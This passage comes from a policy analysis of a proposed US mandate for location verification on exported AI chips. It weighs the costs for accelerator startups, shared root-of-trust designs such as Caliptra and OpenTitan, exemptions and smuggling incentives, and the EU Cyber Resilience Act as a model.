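The Semiconductor Industry Association has fought a mandate, which is odd if a mandate would help Nvidia, one of the association's members. In July 2025, the association and other industry groups, including TechNet, asked the House Foreign Affairs Committee to reconsider the bill's "burdensome" tracking requirements, according to Transformer. They wanted a thorough review of feasibility and standards before Congress legislated.

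This is good evidence that Nvidia was not using the bill to hurt its competitors, but it doesn't show that the competitors would be unharmed. The association speaks for many companies with different interests. Nvidia also had its own reason to resist, since it feared foreign customers would trust its chips less. Under a mandate, it could lose some foreign sales while its smaller rivals lost a larger share of theirs.

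The review that the industry groups requested could help either startups or the largest chip makers. A longer process would give startups more time to redesign their chips, but it would also give the companies with the most engineers and lobbyists more chances to shape the standard.

### Whether verified chips would sell better

Supporters of the bill argue that verification would help American chip companies sell more. In a June 2026 letter, a group of companies that track goods and devices argued that stronger verification would assure chip makers and their customers that they were obeying export rules, according to ProPakistani's *US to Location Track AI Chips to Prevent China Exports* (2026). The group said this could lead to more sales, larger deals, faster export approvals and access to more countries.

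The companies would earn money from providing the verification, so their letter deserves little weight. GeoComply, which has a similar interest, points out that the US Treasury already recommends location data to banks and cryptocurrency firms that must avoid serving people in sanctioned countries. That precedent shows that regulators can use location checks, but not that the checks brought the banks more customers.

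Politicians and advocacy groups, who do not sell the service, have made the same argument. In a March 2026 letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, released by Senator Tom Cotton's office (2026), the bill's lead sponsors wrote that new methods against diversion would "open new markets". The Center for AI Safety Action Fund argues that without verification, Commerce has to either restrict exports broadly, which pushes buyers towards Chinese chips, or approve more exports and accept more smuggling. With verification, Commerce could approve more exports at less risk.

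The reasoning is sound but depends on Commerce relaxing its controls, which the June amendment does not require. Cerebras's licences for the Emirates are mildly encouraging, but nobody has published figures showing that verified chips get approval sooner than unverified ones.

If the benefits appeared, they could at first entrench the largest chip makers further. Nvidia could get faster approvals as soon as Commerce offered them, while a startup without a protected key would have to wait for its next generation of chips. But once the startup had a secure chip, it could gain more than Nvidia in proportion to its size, because one approval for a large foreign data centre could double a small company's sales.

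Some buyers might value the security hardware. DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*, an article critical of the bill, accepts that companies have valid commercial reasons to verify where their chips are. But customers who want attestation can ask for it without a mandate, and a startup that offered it only because the law required it would gain no advantage over competitors, who would have to offer it too.

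### Chip makers outside the rule

DQIndia's main objection is that a government mandate would make foreign buyers suspect that Washington had gained more control over American chips. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* adds that location checks could give attackers a new way into the chips, which would endanger allied countries that use them. Buyers who shared either concern might turn to a supplier the mandate doesn't cover, most obviously Huawei.

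The threat from Huawei is limited for now, since Chinese chip makers remained far behind in both quality and scale as of 2025, according to Transformer. A government that distrusts American tracking may also distrust Chinese hardware just as much. And if the alternative to verification is a broader export ban, as the Center for AI Safety Action Fund argues, a mandate could leave Huawei with fewer customers than the ban would.

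If foreign buyers did leave, startups might suffer more than Nvidia. Nvidia's customers depend on software written for its chips. A startup's foreign customers have already shown they are willing to leave Nvidia, so they may find it easier to switch again. Nvidia could then lose sales abroad and still have a larger share of what American companies sell there.

### Evidence that could settle the question

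Huizenga's amendment would allow a useful comparison because it covers exports but not sales inside the United States. If a startup lost market share to Nvidia abroad but not at home, the rule would be a likely cause, since software lock-in and memory shortages should hurt the startup in both places.

The table lists what each account predicts for the first few years after the final rule.

| What to watch | If the mandate strengthens incumbents | If other barriers matter more |
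|---|---|---|
| Startups' share of accelerator sales | Falls abroad but not in the United States | Moves the same way in both |
| Startups with and without protected keys | Those without keys lose more foreign orders | Both do about equally well |
| Timing of lost orders | Close to the dates when Commerce proposes or enforces the rule | Follows shortages and new chip releases |
| New chip designers | More of them avoid exports or fail to raise money | Funding rises and falls with demand for AI computing |
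| Export approvals | Nvidia's arrive sooner, while startups wait for new hardware | Startups receive theirs about as quickly |

Comparing home and foreign sales would be imperfect, since Commerce could change its licensing policy at the same time. With so few startups, a single contract could also distort the result. If Cerebras lost either of its two large Emirati customers, for example, the loss would look like a collapse in exports, whatever the cause.

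The best data would come from the record of chips abroad that Commerce may choose to keep. The amendment protects confidential business information, so outside researchers could use that record only if Commerce published totals that did not identify customers.

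## Shared designs, exemptions and other ways to lower the burden

Two free designs, Caliptra and OpenTitan, could spare a company still designing its first chip much of the work of meeting a level 2 mandate. They mainly reduce design costs. Operating, certification and delay costs need other remedies, such as shared services, longer notice or exemptions.

### Caliptra

Microsoft, Google, AMD and Nvidia set up Caliptra in 2022. It consists of circuits and firmware that a company builds into a data-centre chip, such as a GPU or a storage controller. Its Apache 2.0 licence lets anyone use, change and sell the design without paying.

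A startup with no security hardware would want version 2.0 or later of Caliptra, which comes much closer to a complete root of trust than version 1.0. Version 1.0, which a CHIPS Alliance presentation dates to February 2024, could identify a chip and sign measurements of its firmware, but the chip needed another security controller for updates and recovery. Large vendors usually have such a controller, but a startup may not. Version 2.0, from April 2025, added a second small processor for firmware specific to the chip, and controllers for the fuses and life-cycle stages.

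CHIPS Alliance (2025) announced version 2.1, which appears to be the latest, in October 2025. Besides ML-DSA signatures, it supports ML-KEM, NIST's post-quantum standard for agreeing on encryption keys.

There is little evidence of products that contain Caliptra. Around the launch, SemiAnalysis expected Microsoft and Google to require it in every computing, networking and storage-controller chip they buy for their data centres. Bryankel reported "broad adoption" in October 2025 but named no products. *Microsoft shows off custom silicon keeping Azure on lockdown*, from the news aggregator Briefly, describes Caliptra 2.0 as standard in Microsoft's 2025 cloud servers. That seems inconsistent with the design's release in April 2025, unless Microsoft built its chips from an unfinished version. According to CHIPS Alliance, Intel and Marvell sent speakers to sessions on Caliptra and related projects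 in October 2026, so companies other than the founders are at least interested.

If Microsoft and Google insist on Caliptra, a startup that wants to sell to them will have to adopt it anyway, so a level 2 mandate would add little to its design costs.

### OpenTitan and commercial alternatives

Google and lowRISC, a non-profit company, started OpenTitan in 2018. Its first product is a separate security chip made by Nuvoton. In March 2026, Google announced that the chip was on sale in Chromebooks and that it expected to deploy the chip in its own data centres later that year (*OpenTitan shipping in production*, 2026). OpenTitan has planned since its early years to move from separate chips to blocks inside larger ones.

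The first OpenTitan chip can check its boot firmware with SLH-DSA, one of NIST's post-quantum signature standards. Google is working on a second generation that will use ML-DSA and ML-KEM for secure boot and attestation. This suggests that attestation on the first chip still depends on older signatures, which would be a drawback for a startup that wants its chips to stay verifiable into the 2030s.

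Caliptra suits a new accelerator because it sits on the main die. A separate OpenTitan chip could help a company whose die is finished, although it gives weaker evidence of where the accelerator is. Fraunhofer IIS's *Transparent, customizable, post-quantum secure, and CRA-compliant* describes a German security chip based on OpenTitan that works alone or as part of a larger chip.

Companies can also buy a commercial product. Microchip (2026) sells separate root-of-trust controllers with post-quantum support, and Rambus licenses blocks for use inside a chip. Menting (2025), in *How Open-Source Frameworks Are Quietly Displacing Proprietary Security IP Blocks*, says open designs are replacing such blocks in cloud computing. Licence prices are not public, however, so nobody can say how much an open design saves. A licensed block could still be cheaper for a startup short of security engineers.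 A $1 million licence would cost as much as two and a half years of one engineer's time at the rate assumed earlier, so it would pay for itself if the supplier's support saved more work than that.

### What the adopter still has to do

The CHIPS Alliance specification for Caliptra 2.1 excludes much of the work that depends on a particular chip or factory. As with any root of trust, the adopter still has to integrate the block, store and provision its keys, adapt the firmware and test the result. The adopter must also add physical defences, such as shielding the fuses from physical inspection, although Caliptra scrambles the secret they hold. The specification does not cover attacks that open the chip's package, so Caliptra alone would not satisfy a level 3 mandate.

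A smaller chip company can also integrate Caliptra, as Axiado has done. Axiado combined it with a physically unclonable function, which provides the device secret, and with its own security processor, which handles updates and recovery. It then demonstrated the design on servers with AMD processors. But Axiado makes security chips, so it already had the specialists that an accelerator startup would have to hire.

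OpenTitan gives some idea of how much work a shared design saves. It took seven years and more than 275 contributors, and over 40,000 automated tests run on it every night. No startup would try to match this for one component. A more modest root of trust, built from scratch, might take 25 engineers 18 months and cost $15 million. If eight engineers could instead integrate Caliptra, a shared design, in the same time for $4.8 million, the startup would save $10.2 million. That is about 20% of revenue for a company that takes in $50 million over the life of the chip and about 1% for one that takes in $1 billion. The team sizes are guesses, but any saving would matter more to the smaller company.

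### One flaw in many chips

If ten companies use the same root of trust, a single mistake could compromise the security of all their chips. Karabulut and Azarderakhsh (2025) reported such a weakness in Caliptra's circuits for post-quantum signatures. An attacker could learn about the chip's secrets by measuring its power consumption.

The case also supports the usual defence of open designs, that outsiders can find weaknesses that might stay secret or unnoticed in a closed design. Outsiders studied the public circuits and reported the problem in January 2025, three months before the release of version 2.0. Version 2.1 includes countermeasures against this type of attack. OpenTitan's partners also arranged for outside testing of actual chips, and Fraunhofer AISEC's *OpenTitan Silicon Evaluation* reports the vulnerabilities the laboratory found and ways to harden the design.

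This defence is weaker once a company has taped out. In a compatibility list, CHIPS Alliance warns designers not to use Caliptra 2.0 hardware releases older than 2.0.2 because of a problem with the boot code. A startup that had already put an older release into silicon would have to respin the chip to follow this advice.

Suppose, for illustration, that each of ten companies designs its own root of trust, and each design has a 10% chance of a serious flaw. On average, one company will be affected. If they all share a better-tested design with a 5% chance of a flaw, the average falls to 0.5, but there is a 5% chance that all ten are affected together. A regulator that relied on attestation for every export might consider the shared design worse.

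The regulator could limit the damage by approving at least two designs and deciding in advance what happens if one fails. It could, for instance, accept inspections until the companies fix or replace their chips. However, two designs may share some flaws. According to Google, Caliptra's developers are adapting parts of OpenTitan for their own block.

### Who controls the design

AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia decide Caliptra's major technical questions by a three-quarters vote. Startups can contribute code and attend meetings, but they have no vote. If each of the four companies has one vote, Nvidia and AMD could together block a change that smaller competitors wanted.

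AMD and Nvidia could not impose a change without support from Microsoft or Google. Both buy chips in large numbers and would presumably like more suppliers, although Google also designs its own accelerators. A startup that disliked a decision could modify the design under the Apache licence. It would then have to repeat some of the testing, and might lose the right to call its block Caliptra, because the four companies control the trademark.

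If an export rule accepted only chips that carried the Caliptra trademark, Nvidia and AMD would have a say in whether their competitors could export. Commerce could avoid this by specifying what a root of trust must do in terms of open standards such as DICE and SPDM, and accepting Caliptra as one of several ways to meet the requirement.

### Sharing certificates and services

Approved reviewers have already examined Caliptra's circuits and firmware under the S.A.F.E. programme. The presentation also describes Caliptra as "FIPS 140-3 Ready", which does not mean it is certified. Each adopter would still have to apply for its own certificate, and the laboratory would test much of the same code each time.

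In a pooled scheme, the adopters would split the cost of one certificate for the common block, and each would need a shorter review of its own connections. If a full certificate costs $200,000 and the shorter review $50,000, ten companies would pay a total of $700,000 instead of $2 million. Each would save $130,000, or only about a quarter of 1% of revenue for the $50 million company.

The time saved could be worth more. With one set of published tests, a startup would not have to be the first to work out what reviewers wanted. Being first lengthened approval times in Stern's study of medical devices. Updates would also be simpler, because a patch to the common firmware would need one retest instead of ten. But buyers and regulators might treat the common certificate as proof that the whole accelerator was secure, although most of the remaining risk lies in how the startup connected the block.

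OpenTitan already pools some testing. Fraunhofer AISEC's *Independent evaluation of the world's first open-source silicon Root of Trust (RoT)* announces that the laboratory will test the designs before and after tape-out.

Startups could share provisioning too. A packaging contractor could run one secure room, with one set of hardware security modules, for several designers. If five companies split a bill of $1 million a year and each kept one engineer to supervise its own keys, each would pay $600,000 a year, compared with at least $800,000 in the earlier level 2 estimate. But a dishonest employee or a successful attack could expose all five companies' keys, so each company would need its own signing key and a way to revoke certificates without the contractor's help.

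Third-party location servers would remove another part of the operating cost. A service that collects location data from many countries may be subject to laws that restrict moving data abroad. Huizenga's amendment would require Commerce to propose how its rule applies in countries with such laws, so each startup would not have to work this out alone.

### More time and a choice of methods

Longer notice may be the most valuable remedy for a company with no root of trust. The company could add the required features to its next chip and keep selling the current one in the meantime, avoiding a respin that costs $20 million to $40 million. A shared design or pooled certificate doesn't help much if the rule takes effect before the next tape-out.

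Commerce could tie the duty to a chip's tape-out date instead of its export date. For example, it could require a root of trust in every accelerator that tapes out more than 18 months after the department publishes its test criteria. Small companies could have 30 months. A calendar deadline for exports would be easier to enforce, but it could take effect a month after a startup tapes out its chip.

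Longer notice leaves more unverified chips in circulation. Companies might also rush designs to tape-out before the deadline or keep selling old chips longer. Commerce could limit this by setting a final date after which no exporter could sell a chip without the hardware.

If Commerce adopted the flexible first phase that CSET recommends, a startup whose chip lacks protected keys could rely on inspections in the meantime. To benefit fully, the startup would need assurance that inspections would remain acceptable until its next chip was ready.

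Allowing different methods also lets smugglers target the chips with weaker checks. If one designer's chips answer a ping every day and another's are inspected four times a year, a smuggler will prefer the second. Commerce could require unannounced visits, or allow inspections only for exporters with few sites, where inspections are also cheapest.

### Exempting small exporters

An exemption removes all four costs, but it leaves some chips without any check. The number of unchecked chips depends on the threshold and on how many companies fall below it.

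Take a threshold based on computing power, measured in H100 equivalents. A company that exports less than the threshold in a year does not have to verify its chips. The most computing power that could go unverified is then

U = n × L × T

where n is the number of exempt companies, L is the yearly threshold and T is the number of years. The table gives the result over three years and compares it with Epoch AI's central estimate of past smuggling to China, 660,000 H100 equivalents.

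| Yearly threshold per company | Five exempt companies | Twenty exempt companies |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 H100 equivalents | 15,000 (2% of the estimate) | 60,000 (9%) |
| 10,000 H100 equivalents | 150,000 (23%) | 600,000 (91%) |

These are upper limits on unverified exports, and most of the chips would presumably go to honest customers. If smugglers diverted a tenth of the chips, they would get between 1,500 and 60,000 H100 equivalents. The lower threshold looks tolerable even with 20 companies, but the higher one could reopen much of the gap the mandate was meant to close.

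The exemption would also draw buyers to exempt startups, including the smugglers that Commerce most wants to catch. Suppose a smuggler wants $25 million worth of accelerators, and daily pings raise the chance of losing the order by 20 percentage points. The pings then add $5 million to the smuggler's expected loss. If moving the smuggler's software to an exempt startup's chips costs less than that, the smuggler will switch. A buyer that wanted 5,000 H100 equivalents could split the order among five startups, each of which might stay under the threshold. Some honest customers would switch too, because they don't want a supplier monitoring their machines.

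The startups' different software would slow this down, as it does for anyone leaving Nvidia. Export licences would still apply, since an exemption from verification need not cover licensing.

Another difficulty is that a company would bear the full cost as soon as it crossed the threshold. For example, a company with a gross profit of $12,500 a chip might face a limit of 3,000 chips over three years. If crossing the limit cost at least $7.4 million, the company would need to sell about 590 chips beyond it to recover the money. If it expected to sell only 3,400 in total, it would make more money by stopping at 3,000.

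A sales threshold would be easier to check from a company's accounts, but it would exempt more computing power whenever chips became cheaper. At $25,000 per H100 equivalent, $25 million in annual sales covers 1,000 H100 equivalents. If the price halves, it covers 2,000. A threshold based on computing power would avoid this, but Commerce would need a fair way to compare a wafer-sized processor with a GPU. With either threshold, Commerce would have to count affiliated companies together so that a large exporter couldn't be split into several small ones.

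A partial exemption seems safer than a complete one because it leaves smugglers fewer gaps to exploit. Small exporters could go without a root of trust but still have to keep records and accept inspections. This would remove most of the cost for a company with a few foreign sites. Commerce could also cap the total computing power exported under the exemption, so that the arrival of many new chip companies would not weaken the mandate.

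### What Europe offers small firms

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act helps small companies comply instead of exempting them. It sets security requirements for hardware and software with a data connection, and probably covers accelerators sold in Europe. Companies have had to report exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents since 11 September 2026, and the main duties begin on 11 December 2027. The act does not require location checks, so it is useful here only as an example of how a law can treat small companies.

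The text of the act, published by the European Union, gives them several kinds of relief:

- Companies with fewer than 250 employees, including startups, pay reduced fees for conformity assessment, the process of showing that a product meets the requirements.
- Companies with fewer than 50 employees can submit their technical documents in a simplified form.
- Companies with fewer than 50 employees cannot be fined for missing the deadline for the first warning about an exploited vulnerability or severe incident.
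- National governments are to offer training and advice and to support testing where appropriate, and they may set up controlled test environments.

None of this postpones the main deadline for small companies. In most cases they also have to fix vulnerabilities for at least five years, according to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), so the largest operating costs remain.

Some of the help is late. The act requires the European Commission to create the simplified form, but the Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page for small companies still says it "may" do so. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *Simplifying the Cyber Resilience Act* advertises a session for companies to tell officials which documents were most burdensome. The first technical standard came out on 18 November 2026, and the Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act* reports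 that more than 30 are in preparation. Companies that wait for the standard on their product may have only a few months to apply it.

The European Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation* introduces July 2026 guidance with 67 practical examples, written with small companies in mind. Orrick explains that companies can keep selling an older design unchanged if a risk assessment shows that its existing protections are good enough. A similar provision in an American rule could spare some startups a respin, but only if their chips already had adequate protection, which would rule out chips with no protected key.

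Small companies seem to need the help. The *SME CRA Survey Report* (2026) by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, analyses 194 responses from companies with fewer than 250 employees. Companies with 50 or more employees scored about one point higher than those with fewer than ten on a five-point scale of security practice. More than half of respondents had little or no understanding of conformity assessment, and over 70% wanted templates for their technical documents. The respondents were volunteers and most were not hardware makers, so the survey is weak evidence about chip designers, but the demand for templates suggests that Commerce could help startups cheaply by publishing model documents.

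The employee limits would work poorly for AI chips. Cerebras has too many employees for any of the special provisions, and a company that can raise $1 billion is unlikely to have fewer than 50 employees. Yet a chip designer with 200 employees could export a great deal of computing power because TSMC does the manufacturing. A limit based on exports would match the risk better than one based on staff.

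The act's treatment of open designs is more useful as a model. lowRISC notes that a company selling a product that contains an open design has the main duty to comply, but must also report vulnerabilities to the design's maintainers and share any fixes it develops. A similar requirement in an American rule would reduce the danger of a flaw in a shared design, because one company's fix would reach the others. lowRISC also plans to publish machine-readable lists of its designs' components in 2027, which adopters can use in their own compliance documents. It has an interest in promoting its designs, but any maintainer could offer these savings.

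### Public funding

European grants are small by the standards of chip design. The EU's SECURE project has a budget of nearly €22 million, of which €16 million goes to small companies, according to CCB's *European SECURE project to strengthen cybersecurity of SMEs* (2025). RVO's *SECURE* describes a round of grants, open until 29 January 2027, that will divide €11.5 million among about 383 projects. Each project can receive at most €30,000, which would pay one security engineer for about a month.

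A useful programme for accelerator designers would have fewer recipients and much larger grants. Covering half of the $4.8 million integration cost for each of ten startups would cost $24 million. Some of the money would go to companies that could afford the work or would have done it anyway, so the government could limit grants to companies with low sales and little cash. It would also have to pay in stages, since a startup with no revenue cannot wait for a refund after certification.

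A government could spend the same $24 million employing 40 engineers for 18 months to improve the shared designs. They could write tests for the connections between Caliptra and the rest of an accelerator, or build a complete example for a common TSMC process. Every designer, including Nvidia, would benefit, but the startups would save more because they have more of the work left to do.

The June amendment would require Commerce to support research where necessary when it assesses enhanced mechanisms, for example on threat models and on sharing information without exposing trade secrets. The text provides no money for this research or for the incentives that Commerce would have to develop.

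### Which remedies help a startup with no root of trust

The table compares the remedies for a startup whose current accelerator has no protected key. The size of each saving is a judgement based on the illustrations above.

| Remedy | Design | Operation | Certification | Delay | Main new problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared design | Large saving | Little | Some: reusable tests | Some, if adopted before tape-out | One flaw can affect many companies |
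| Pooled certification | None | Cheaper updates | Large saving, but on a small cost | Some | False confidence in the whole chip |
| Shared provisioning and verification | Little | Moderate saving | Little | Little | One attack can expose several companies |
| Public funding | Up to the size of the grant | Usually none | Up to the size of the grant | None, except by paying for more staff | Money for work already planned |
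| Longer notice | Avoids a respin | Postponed | Postponed | Large saving | More unverified chips in the meantime |
| Choice of methods | Avoided while inspections remain acceptable | Depends on the number of sites | Avoided at first | Large saving | Smugglers prefer the weakest method |
| Full exemption | Avoided | Avoided | Avoided | Avoided | Buyers shift to exempt chips |

The most useful combination is inspections for the current chip, enough notice to put a root of trust in the next one, and a shared design that makes the root of trust affordable. If the startup takes in $50 million over three years from each chip and has four foreign sites, inspections of the current chip would cost $720,000, or 1.4% of revenue. For the next chip, it would spend $4.8 million on integrating Caliptra, $70,000 on a pooled certificate and $1.8 million on keys and verification over three years. The total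 of about $6.7 million is 13% of revenue, compared with 55% to 122% for a level 2 mandate that forced a respin.

A grant covering half the cost of the integration work would bring the 13% down to 8.5%, still above the 5% that Petrie and Aarne thought buyers might accept. To reach 5%, the startup would need about $85 million of revenue with the grant, or $133 million without it. If it expected to stay smaller than that, it would have to keep relying on inspections or a partial exemption.
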